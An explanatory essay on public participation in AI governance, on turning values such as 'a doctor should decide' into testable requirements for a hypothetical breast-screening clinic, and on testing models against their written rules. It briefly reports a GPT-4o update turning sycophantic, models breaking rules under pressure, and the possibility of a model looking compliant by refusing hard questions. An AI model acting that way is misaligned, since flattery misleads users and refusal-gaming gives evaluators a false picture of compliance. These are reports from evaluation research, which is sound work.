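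OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random rankings would have agreed half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from human preference data, which could make it agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

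To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI tried both an automated process and a researcher who read the responses. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated process had missed. But one researcher can't read a million people's answers, so if OpenAI wants to involve many more people, it may have to accept understanding their answers less well.

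OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't practical. One of the updates concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI published the participants' answers but didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also didn't report whether its models behaved more as the participants wanted after the changes.

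OpenAI had a fair reason not to adopt every popular proposal. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a request for a persuasive political message can look harmless until thousands of people use the same feature to manipulate voters. That is also a reason to let participants discuss the wider risk before they decide. Neither company's exercise gave people much chance to hear evidence and argue with each other.

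### A citizens' jury on AI in Irish healthcare

In a citizens' jury, a small group of people hears from experts, debates a question and makes recommendations. Pop Stefanija and Heyman held one with Brussels residents about using AI to distribute electricity during shortages, when giving power to one household can mean taking it from another (*Deliberating the algorithmic future*, 2026).

*IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes a jury that considered whether Ireland should use more AI in healthcare. IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, organised it. An independent process selected 24 people at random from 371 applications, using census data to make the group diverse in age, gender, location, ethnicity and education. Between September and December 2024, the jurors attended six online sessions with experts and met for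 a weekend to write recommendations.

Jurors rated each proposal on a scale from "love it" through "live with it" to "loathe it". A proposal passed only if at least 80% of them were willing to live with it, so five opponents could block it when all 24 voted. This is a much stricter test than a simple majority, although it can favour recommendations vague enough for nearly everyone to accept. The jurors had volunteered, so they may have been more interested in health or technology than most people.

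The jury made 25 recommendations, based on a belief that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", as The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports. It wanted a regulator with legal powers to license AI users and punish breaches, an independent commissioner to handle complaints, plans for what hospitals would do if AI failed, and a national strategy by 2026. But the jurors supported the early use of low-risk tools under human supervision to relieve pressure on the health service, according to Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025).

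The jury got its strategy on time when the government launched AI for Care on 11 March 2026 (HSE, *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare*, 2026). At the launch, the health minister stressed mandatory human oversight and said that AI should strengthen human relationships in healthcare rather than replace them. Ward (2026), a partner at the consultancy EY, writes in *Strategy meets reality* that the strategy is grounded in the jury's recommendations. The official announcement, Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland's first national AI for Care Strategy*, instead presents it as fulfilling a commitment in the government's own programme. The jury may have influenced the strategy, but the government might well have written something similar without the jury.

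The jury's stronger demand, for a regulator that could punish hospitals for breaking the rules, has made less progress. The announcement promises governance and guidance but doesn't mention a new regulator for AI in healthcare. The existing Health Information and Quality Authority has since published national guidance meant to promote awareness and good practice. This could help patients find out what to expect when AI is involved in their care, but it is still far from what the jury wanted.

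In RTÉ's *Healthcare unions express concern over AI policy*, health workers' unions say that the government published the strategy without adequately engaging their representatives. The nurses' and midwives' union called for "codesign at the heart of all steps", with time and money for staff to take part, and another union sought an urgent meeting with the health service's chief technology officer. The health department replied that it welcomed the unions' input on implementation. But the government had already settled the strategy, so the unions could influence how hospitals used AI but not the strategy itself. A jury of citizens can't fill this gap, because its members may know little about how a hospital ward works.

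### Criticisms of participation

Critics worry that participation can make a project look democratic without changing who holds power. Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They also point out that people already contribute to AI by labelling data or using websites, often without pay or recognition. Asking them to attend workshops for free would add to that unpaid work.

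One remedy is to pay participants, and a hospital could give staff time off their normal duties to take part. But payment doesn't give people influence, and those who depend on the money may be reluctant to criticise whoever provides it. The Örebro union took a better approach by demanding that the employer fund an independent union investigation and count the cost as part of the investment in the new system.

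Developers usually choose who takes part, and their choices can exclude the people who most need a say. The Anthropic exercise excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, even though a chatbot may answer their calls to the housing office. OpenAI's required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Independent selection, like the Irish jury's, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A random group of 24 may include nobody with a rare disease or a severe disability, so an organiser may need to invite more people from small groups that the system could seriously harm.

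The most important decision may also come before anyone is invited to take part. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that people were mostly consulted and rarely given real control. Participants in both companies' exercises could say how a chatbot should behave, but they were not asked whether the companies should build more powerful ones.

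A public exercise can leave open whether to use AI at all. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, describe a jury of 30 adults who considered under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors welcomed AI provided that there was strong governance, and their support means more because they could have answered "none".

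*Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. A patients' group that thinks a hospital has already decided may do better to stay away than to let the hospital advertise the group's involvement. People can also build their own tools instead of improving someone else's. The paper's example is Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, evaluate their employers.

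A general power to refuse is harder to defend. If radiologists could veto any software that reduced the need for them, they might protect their jobs while women waited longer for results. Workers can also disagree with each other. UTOPIA's researchers worried that rivalry between graphic workers and journalists would prevent the unions from using what the project had achieved. And a company that is legally responsible for a chatbot's safety can't reasonably let 1,000 strangers make the final decision on every rule. These are good reasons to limit a veto to the matters that affect its holders most, such as a worker's safety or a patient's own data, but not to deny people all power, especially over systems they can't easily avoid.

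### Signs of real influence

A useful sign is that people take part while the organiser can still change course. Patients who join a breast clinic's discussion before the clinic signs a contract could persuade it to keep two human readers, but those who join afterwards may be able to change only the leaflet. It also matters whether participants can add their own questions, as the Örebro union did when it moved the discussion from when repairs should happen to who should plan them.

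Participants also need information from sources other than the organiser. Ehn thought the most important condition for unions to take part in design was an independent effort to build up knowledge. Patients who hear about screening software only from its maker will struggle to know what the maker has left out. The clinic could let patients choose some of the experts, including one who opposes the plan.

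Organisers can commit to responding to participants' recommendations before they know what those will be. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists promised in advance to consider the Australian jury's recommendations and respond publicly, according to University of Wollongong's *Artificial intelligence in health*. The promise didn't oblige the college to agree, but it made the jury harder to ignore quietly. A permanent body could check whether organisers had kept such promises. A report described in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI for this kind of continuing role.

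The strongest evidence that participants had influence is a decision the organiser would probably not have made without them. OpenAI had already written its Model Spec when it found 80% agreement with it, so that agreement isn't influence, though it may be good news about the rules. A breast clinic could publish its plan before consulting patients, then list what it changed, which suggestions it refused, and why. It could also show those patients the revised plan and ask whether it matched what they had meant.

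## Turning expectations into requirements and tests

When patients tell a breast clinic that "a doctor should decide", they state an aim that is too vague for an engineer to implement or an auditor to check. They might want a doctor to look at every scan, to be free to reject the software's advice, or to answer for mistakes. The clinic has to choose among these meanings and turn its choice into a requirement it can test. That requirement may not capture what patients meant, so the clinic could pass its own test without giving them what they asked for.

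### Values, norms and design requirements

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed describing this path as a values hierarchy with three levels. Van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values* that a value is a general description of something worth pursuing, such as safety. A norm is what respecting that value means in a particular setting, and a design requirement is specific enough to guide the people building the system.

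| Value behind "a doctor should decide" | Norm for the clinic | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A doctor catches the software's serious errors | She records her opinion before the software's appears |
| Answerability | A named doctor can explain each decision | The record shows who decided and why |
| Discretion | A doctor can depart from the software's advice | She can overrule it without a manager's permission |

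Designers can start with a value and work down to requirements, or start with a requirement and work up by asking what it is for. If nobody can explain why a reader has to tick a second confirmation box, the clinic can probably drop the box.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) stress in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* that designers can't simply deduce the lower levels of the hierarchy from the higher ones. Two radiologists could agree that safety matters but disagree about whether hiding the software's opinion makes women safer. The hierarchy at least shows them where they disagree. A requirement can also be a means to a norm, contribute to it, make it possible or remove an obstacle to it. Enough reading time, for example, makes careful reading possible but doesn't guarantee it, so a clinic that checked only the time would not be testing the quality of the radiologists' judgement.

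Meaning can be lost at the first step if people use one word for different things. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees their data and to change that choice later. "Decide" is also ambiguous. A patient may think it means forming an opinion from the scan, while a manager may think it includes approving the software's opinion.

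Designers can also keep a task's result but lose what people valued in how someone did it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts patients out of bed. It could do this safely, but a carer who lifts a patient also builds a relationship with her, and she may then be more honest about her symptoms. Similarly, a letter could tell a woman that she needs more tests as accurately as a clinician could. But if talking to the clinician also makes her more likely to go for the tests, a requirement that covered only the information would miss part of the conversation's purpose.

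### The IEEE 7000 process

IEEE, an international engineering association, published a standard in 2021 for carrying values through a whole project. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart adopted it the next year. Its use is voluntary. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets out five processes, which a screening service could apply as follows:

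1. **Explore the context.** The team describes how the software would work in the clinic and whom it would affect.
2. **Elicit and rank values.** Patients, staff and others say what they hope for and fear, and the team puts the resulting values in order.
3. **Define ethical requirements.** The team turns each value into something the clinic or the software must do.
4. **Design around the risks.** The team asks what could stop each requirement from being fulfilled and adds safeguards.
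5. **Manage transparency.** Throughout the project, the team shares what it has decided and why.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the steps in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*. Suppose women want honesty about who reads their scans. Honesty is the core value, and knowing that software is involved is one of its "value qualities", the forms the value takes in practice. The team then writes an ethical value requirement, such as an invitation that non-specialists can understand, and can set a threshold for testing it. Some women don't read English, which is a threat to that requirement, and a translated letter is a control against it. A numbered record called the Value Register links these items, so an auditor who finds a translated letter can trace it back to honesty.

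Some requirements concern the organisation, not the software. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a shop's app with a button that lets older customers call for help. The button is useless unless the shop hires enough staff to respond. Similarly, a radiologist's power to overrule software is of little use if the clinic has nobody free to settle the dispute.

In the same shop, one group of students read a list of common ethical principles before analysing the app, and named privacy as its most important ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list and talked to the customers, who cared most about being helped. A standard list can therefore hide what matters in a particular place. But customers can overlook things too, so the team also consults the law and the philosophical literature.

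Following the process doesn't guarantee a fair result. Executives and representatives of the affected groups rank the values by their importance to the organisation, which could let a hospital put its budget first. The standard limits this with criteria that cover, among other things, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means. Starting the process late can also limit what it changes. At a telemedicine company that had already settled its business purpose, managers were only somewhat willing to change course.

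Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. But the figure comes from Spiekermann's own case studies, and she was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. Listing a harm also doesn't prevent it, so the figure is weak evidence that the finished systems are better.

### A specification for breast screening

A hypothetical clinic screens 50,000 women a year. Its screening software directly affects the women, the staff who read their scans, the clinicians who explain recalls, and the trainees who need practice. Patients waiting for other scans never encounter the software, but they wait longer if screening takes up more of the radiologists' time.

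In consultations, patients say that a doctor should decide. But many of the people who read medical images in Britain are radiographers, not doctors, so the clinic asks patients what they meant. Patients accept a trained radiographer as long as a radiologist settles disagreements. If the clinic hadn't asked, it might have written "qualified reader" into its plan and quietly changed what patients had asked for.

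The clinic then gives each step a level on the Human Agency Scale, from H1 (the software works alone) to H5 (a person is involved continuously).

| Step | Who does it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Score the scan for risk | Software | H1 |
| First reading of every scan | A trained reader | H5 |
| Second reading of the 90% with the lowest scores | Software | H1 |
| Second reading of the 10% with the highest scores | Another trained reader | H5 |
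| Settle disagreements | A radiologist, who can see the software's marks | H4 |
| Explain a recall | A clinician | H5 |

These levels aren't enough to test, because they don't show how long a reader has or whether anyone listens to her. The next table adds requirements, tests and thresholds. **All of its numbers are invented.**

| Expectation | Requirement | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained person judges every scan | The first reader records an opinion before the software's result appears | Check the system's logs | 100% of scans |
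| She has time to look | Readers have an average of at least 60 seconds per scan and read at most 50 an hour | Compare the rota with the logs | 95% of shifts |
| People catch serious errors | The human readings can lead to a recall that the software didn't recommend | Mix in past scans, including 100 cancers that the software missed | Recall at least 60 of the 100, and at most 3% of healthy women the software correctly cleared |
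| Staff can overrule the software | A radiologist needs no manager's approval to reject its result | Try it, then survey staff anonymously | It works every time, and 90% of staff expect no penalty |
| Patients know who reads their scans | The invitation explains this in plain language | Ask 200 women who have read it | 85% answer correctly |
| Someone explains a recall | A clinician offers to talk before further tests | Survey women who were recalled | 95% remember the offer |

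Chance can affect whether the clinic passes. If its staff would really catch only 55% of the cancers that the software misses, they would still find at least 60 of these 100 about one time in five. They would need to find at least 69 for the clinic to be 95% confident that their true rate is above 60%. The clinic would also have to compare the whole process with two human readers on ordinary scans, because a set chosen for the software's mistakes makes people look good.

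The clinic can't determine from statistics whether 60% is acceptable. That threshold allows people to miss up to 40 of every 100 cancers that the software missed. Patients should know this before they help choose the threshold.

The requirements can also conflict. Raising the first reader's time from 60 to 90 seconds would add about 417 hours of reading a year at the clinic, which could lengthen the wait for other patients. Van de Poel describes several ways to handle such conflicts. The clinic could put a value on each outcome and look for the best total, or set a minimum for each and accept any design that meets them all. It could also look for a new design that avoids the conflict, or specify the same value differently. For example, it could give the extra 30 seconds only to the 10% of scans with the highest scores, which would add about 42 hours a year. Starting with those scans is probably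 best, although it wouldn't help a woman whose cancer the software scored as low-risk.

### Combining views that conflict

People may still disagree about the plan. Suppose the clinic asks 1,000 people, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, about two options. Under option X, software replaces the second reader for every scan and results arrive within a week. Under option Y, two people read the highest-risk scans and results take two weeks.

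| | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Approval overall | Group approvals multiplied | Lowest group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 90% | 30% | 66% | 0.27 | 30% |
| Option Y | 60% | 65% | 62% | 0.39 | 60% |

A simple count puts X first, because 660 people approve of it and 620 approve of Y. Polis, the website Anthropic used for its public constitution, has a measure called group-aware consensus that multiplies the groups' approval rates, which puts Y first. Remesh, another platform for large discussions, uses the lowest of those rates and would also choose Y.

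The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives Polis's calculation in full. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first total by the second. This stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme score, but it barely changes the result for groups as large as these.

A simple count gives every person equal weight. Multiplying the groups' approval rates protects a smaller group from being outvoted by a larger one, since a very low rate in any group pulls the product down. But it can give a few people a great deal of power. If group A had 980 members and group B only 20, with the same approval rates, Y would still win by 0.38 to 0.29, although 89% of people would approve of X and only 60% of Y. This result might be right if the 20 were disabled women who couldn't use the new service, but it would be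 much harder to defend if they were suppliers protecting a contract.

Multiplying the groups' approval rates doesn't always favour even support, either. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) consider two groups, with 70 and 30 members, and a statement approved by 60 people. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If 30 of the larger group and all 30 of the smaller group approve, the product rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group disapproves. Using the lower of the two approval rates as the score would favour the even split.

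The result also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose the clinic divided the same 1,000 people into two equal age groups, each with 300 members of group A and 200 of group B. Approval would be 66% for X and 62% for Y in each, so multiplying the approval rates would now put X first. Polis tries to avoid arbitrary groups by putting people with similar votes together, but a single division can still miss other disagreements. Blair and colleagues propose dividing people in many ways, according to whether they approved each of the other statements, and averaging the results. In their tests, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's approach.

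Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, suggests that no rule will remove these difficulties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no such rule can do all of the following:

- Work for any combination of individual rankings.
- Rank one option above another whenever everyone does.
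- Compare two options using only people's rankings of those two.
- Avoid letting one person always decide.

Approval votes aren't rankings, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but they leave out preferences that rankings record. A woman who loves X and can barely tolerate Y might tick both, and her votes wouldn't show that she prefers X. Polis also forms its groups from votes on all the statements, so votes on a separate statement about parking could change the groups and therefore whether X or Y comes first.

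Majorities can approve requirements that contradict each other. Suppose three panel members agree that software should replace the second reader if and only if it is accurate enough and patients accept it. One thinks both conditions hold and supports replacement. Another thinks only the first holds, and the third thinks only the second does, so both oppose replacement. Two of the three then believe the software is accurate enough and two believe patients accept it, but two oppose replacement. *Belief aggregation on argument maps in diverse and polarised groups* simulated groups of 51 and found that inconsistent majority opinions were much more likely in diverse groups than in similar ones. The clinic should therefore check the combined requirements for contradictions before giving them to engineers.

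The clinic should also choose its voting rule before it sees the votes, so that nobody can pick a rule to get the answer they want. If different rules put different options first, the clinic could publish the result for each group and look for a third option. Van de Poel describes a method in which designers include features that nearly everyone wants and avoid those that some people strongly oppose. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes an approach that keeps several statements representing distinct opinions instead of looking for one consensus. Such a set of statements suits a report to managers, but the clinic still has to decide who reads the scans.

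### Written principles and rated examples

A clinic can write a detailed specification for one screening program, but a general-purpose model also answers questions about mammograms from people its developer knows nothing about. Developers therefore combine written principles with training on judgements of which answers are better.

The judgements have to become numbers before a model can learn from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual assumption, which is that people are more likely to choose an answer the more they value it. If answers 1 and 2 have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, a common version is:

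**probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))**

Suppose a user asks what her mammogram report means. Answer 1 interprets the report, and answer 2 advises her to ask her doctor. In one group of 600 raters, 80% prefer answer 1, and in another group of 400, 30% do. Overall, 600 of the 1,000 raters prefer answer 1, so its score should be about 0.4 higher than answer 2's. A model trained to get the highest score would tend to interpret the report for everyone, although 70% of the second group preferred the advice to ask a doctor. Pooling ratings therefore has the same weakness as a majority count.

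Written principles can give raters a shared standard, but training may still lead the model to depart from it. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published rules. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that including the content of a norm in a system doesn't make the system follow it.

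### Testing whether a model follows its rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 16 models from six developers in *SpecEval*. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test questions for each. A model then judged whether each answer complied with the statement. When each company's own model judged the answers, Anthropic's model complied with its developer's principles in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

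The researchers chose questions that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so the failure rate of nearly a fifth for Anthropic's model doesn't measure how often it broke its rules in ordinary conversations. The companies' documents also differ, so a company with easier rules could score higher without having a better model. All the models are now old, but the method still works for newer ones.

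Rhodes and Singer (2026), who work for Confidential Core AI, extended this kind of test to laws and professional rules in *BMMS*. They collected 1,003 obligations from 11 documents and asked three AI models to identify those that an AI could keep or break in a single response or action. The share that at least two models classified this way was 68% in AI developers' own documents but only 25% in rules on financial conduct. Many laws apply to the company providing the AI rather than to the software. For example, the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and testing a model's answers can't establish whether the provider has done so.

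For each rule they tested, Rhodes and Singer wrote four questions, starting with a direct request and ending with an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. GPT-4o, an older model, failed 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's document. Two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the strict rules in Anthropic's. If one bad answer in four counts as failing a rule, a model could fail most rules even though it answered most questions well.

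The judge can also affect the result. Rhodes and Singer used a Claude model as their main judge, which might have favoured other Claude models. When they repeated the scoring with judges from two other companies, the models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital that required a score of 0.8 could therefore approve or reject the same model depending on which judge it used. The hospital should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions before it sets a threshold.

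### Checks after release

A system that passes its tests before release can still fail later, because the software, its users or their expectations may change. Van de Poel gives the example of an energy-saving product that is cheaper to run, so people use it more and cancel out the saving. In screening, quicker reading might encourage a service to invite more women at low risk, which could produce more false alarms. Testing the software on old scans wouldn't reveal this.

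The override rate could fall because the software has improved or because staff have stopped checking it, so the clinic should also look at how staff perform on the past scans with known outcomes. If staff used to catch 65 of the 100 missed cancers and now catch 40, the clinic has a problem even if nobody has complained.

Complaints and appeals reveal problems that the clinic didn't think to test, such as a letter that frightens people. But a woman can't complain about software if she doesn't know the clinic used it, and one whose cancer the process missed has no reason to appeal until she becomes ill. The clinic should also have people re-read a random sample of cleared scans. It could let any woman request a second human reading and record how often that changes the result, though the women who ask may not be typical.

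The clinic could check whether readers are losing skill by testing each of them on a set of past scans without the software, before it is introduced and every year afterwards. If each set includes 50 cancers, chance could easily hide a fall of six percentage points in one reader's detection rate, the size of the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study. With 20 readers, the clinic would have 1,000 readings of cancers each year and a good chance of noticing a fall of that size across the group. It should use the results to arrange practice rather than to punish readers, who might otherwise try to avoid the test.

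The clinic also needs to ask people again what they expect. Van de Poel notes that a new value can emerge, an old one can become relevant or more important, and people can change what they mean by a value. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made some people feel watched even when it wasn't recording, so protecting recorded data was no longer enough to respect their privacy. Patients might come to think that "a doctor should decide" includes a right to know which company trained the software.

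Asking patients the same questions every year would show whether their answers had changed, and open questions could show why. The clinic should survey both people who are new to screening and people who are used to the software, because habit can lower expectations. It should also rerun its tests after every major software update and name someone who can suspend the system if it fails.

### Passing the test but missing the expectation

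One of OpenAI's rules shows how a test can reward the wrong behaviour. The rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic safety advice and acknowledge their lack of expertise. Ahmed and colleagues found that several models explained how to perform CPR. The judges marked these answers as breaking the rule, although CPR could save the person's life. Training a model to score better on this test might make it less helpful in an emergency.

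Rhodes and Singer's main measure also leaves out questions that a model declines to answer, so a model could appear more compliant by refusing the hardest ones, without meeting any more obligations. They propose measuring excessive refusal separately. The invented specification limits unnecessary recalls for a similar reason, since a reader could otherwise pass by recalling every woman.

Other requirements in that specification are easier to get around. A reader in a hurry could click "no recall" after two seconds to reveal the software's result, then change her answer to match it. The logs would still show that she recorded an opinion first. She could also satisfy the rule on reading time by leaving a scan open while she answered emails. The clinic could look for very fast first opinions and frequent changes, but readers might learn to avoid those patterns too. Known-outcome scans are harder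 to game as long as readers can't recognise them, so the clinic would need to replace them regularly.

A clinic can honestly pass a test without meeting the expectation behind it. If 85% of women understand that software reads their scans, the invitation has informed them as intended, but half of them might still think the arrangement is wrong. The Value Register should therefore link each test to the expectation behind it, and the clinic should ask some of the patients who stated that expectation to review real examples. It could show them, without identifying anyone, how long a reader looked at a scan, what she wrote and what happened when she disagreed with the software. If the patients concluded that nobody had really made a decision, the clinic would need to change both the test and the way its staff worked.
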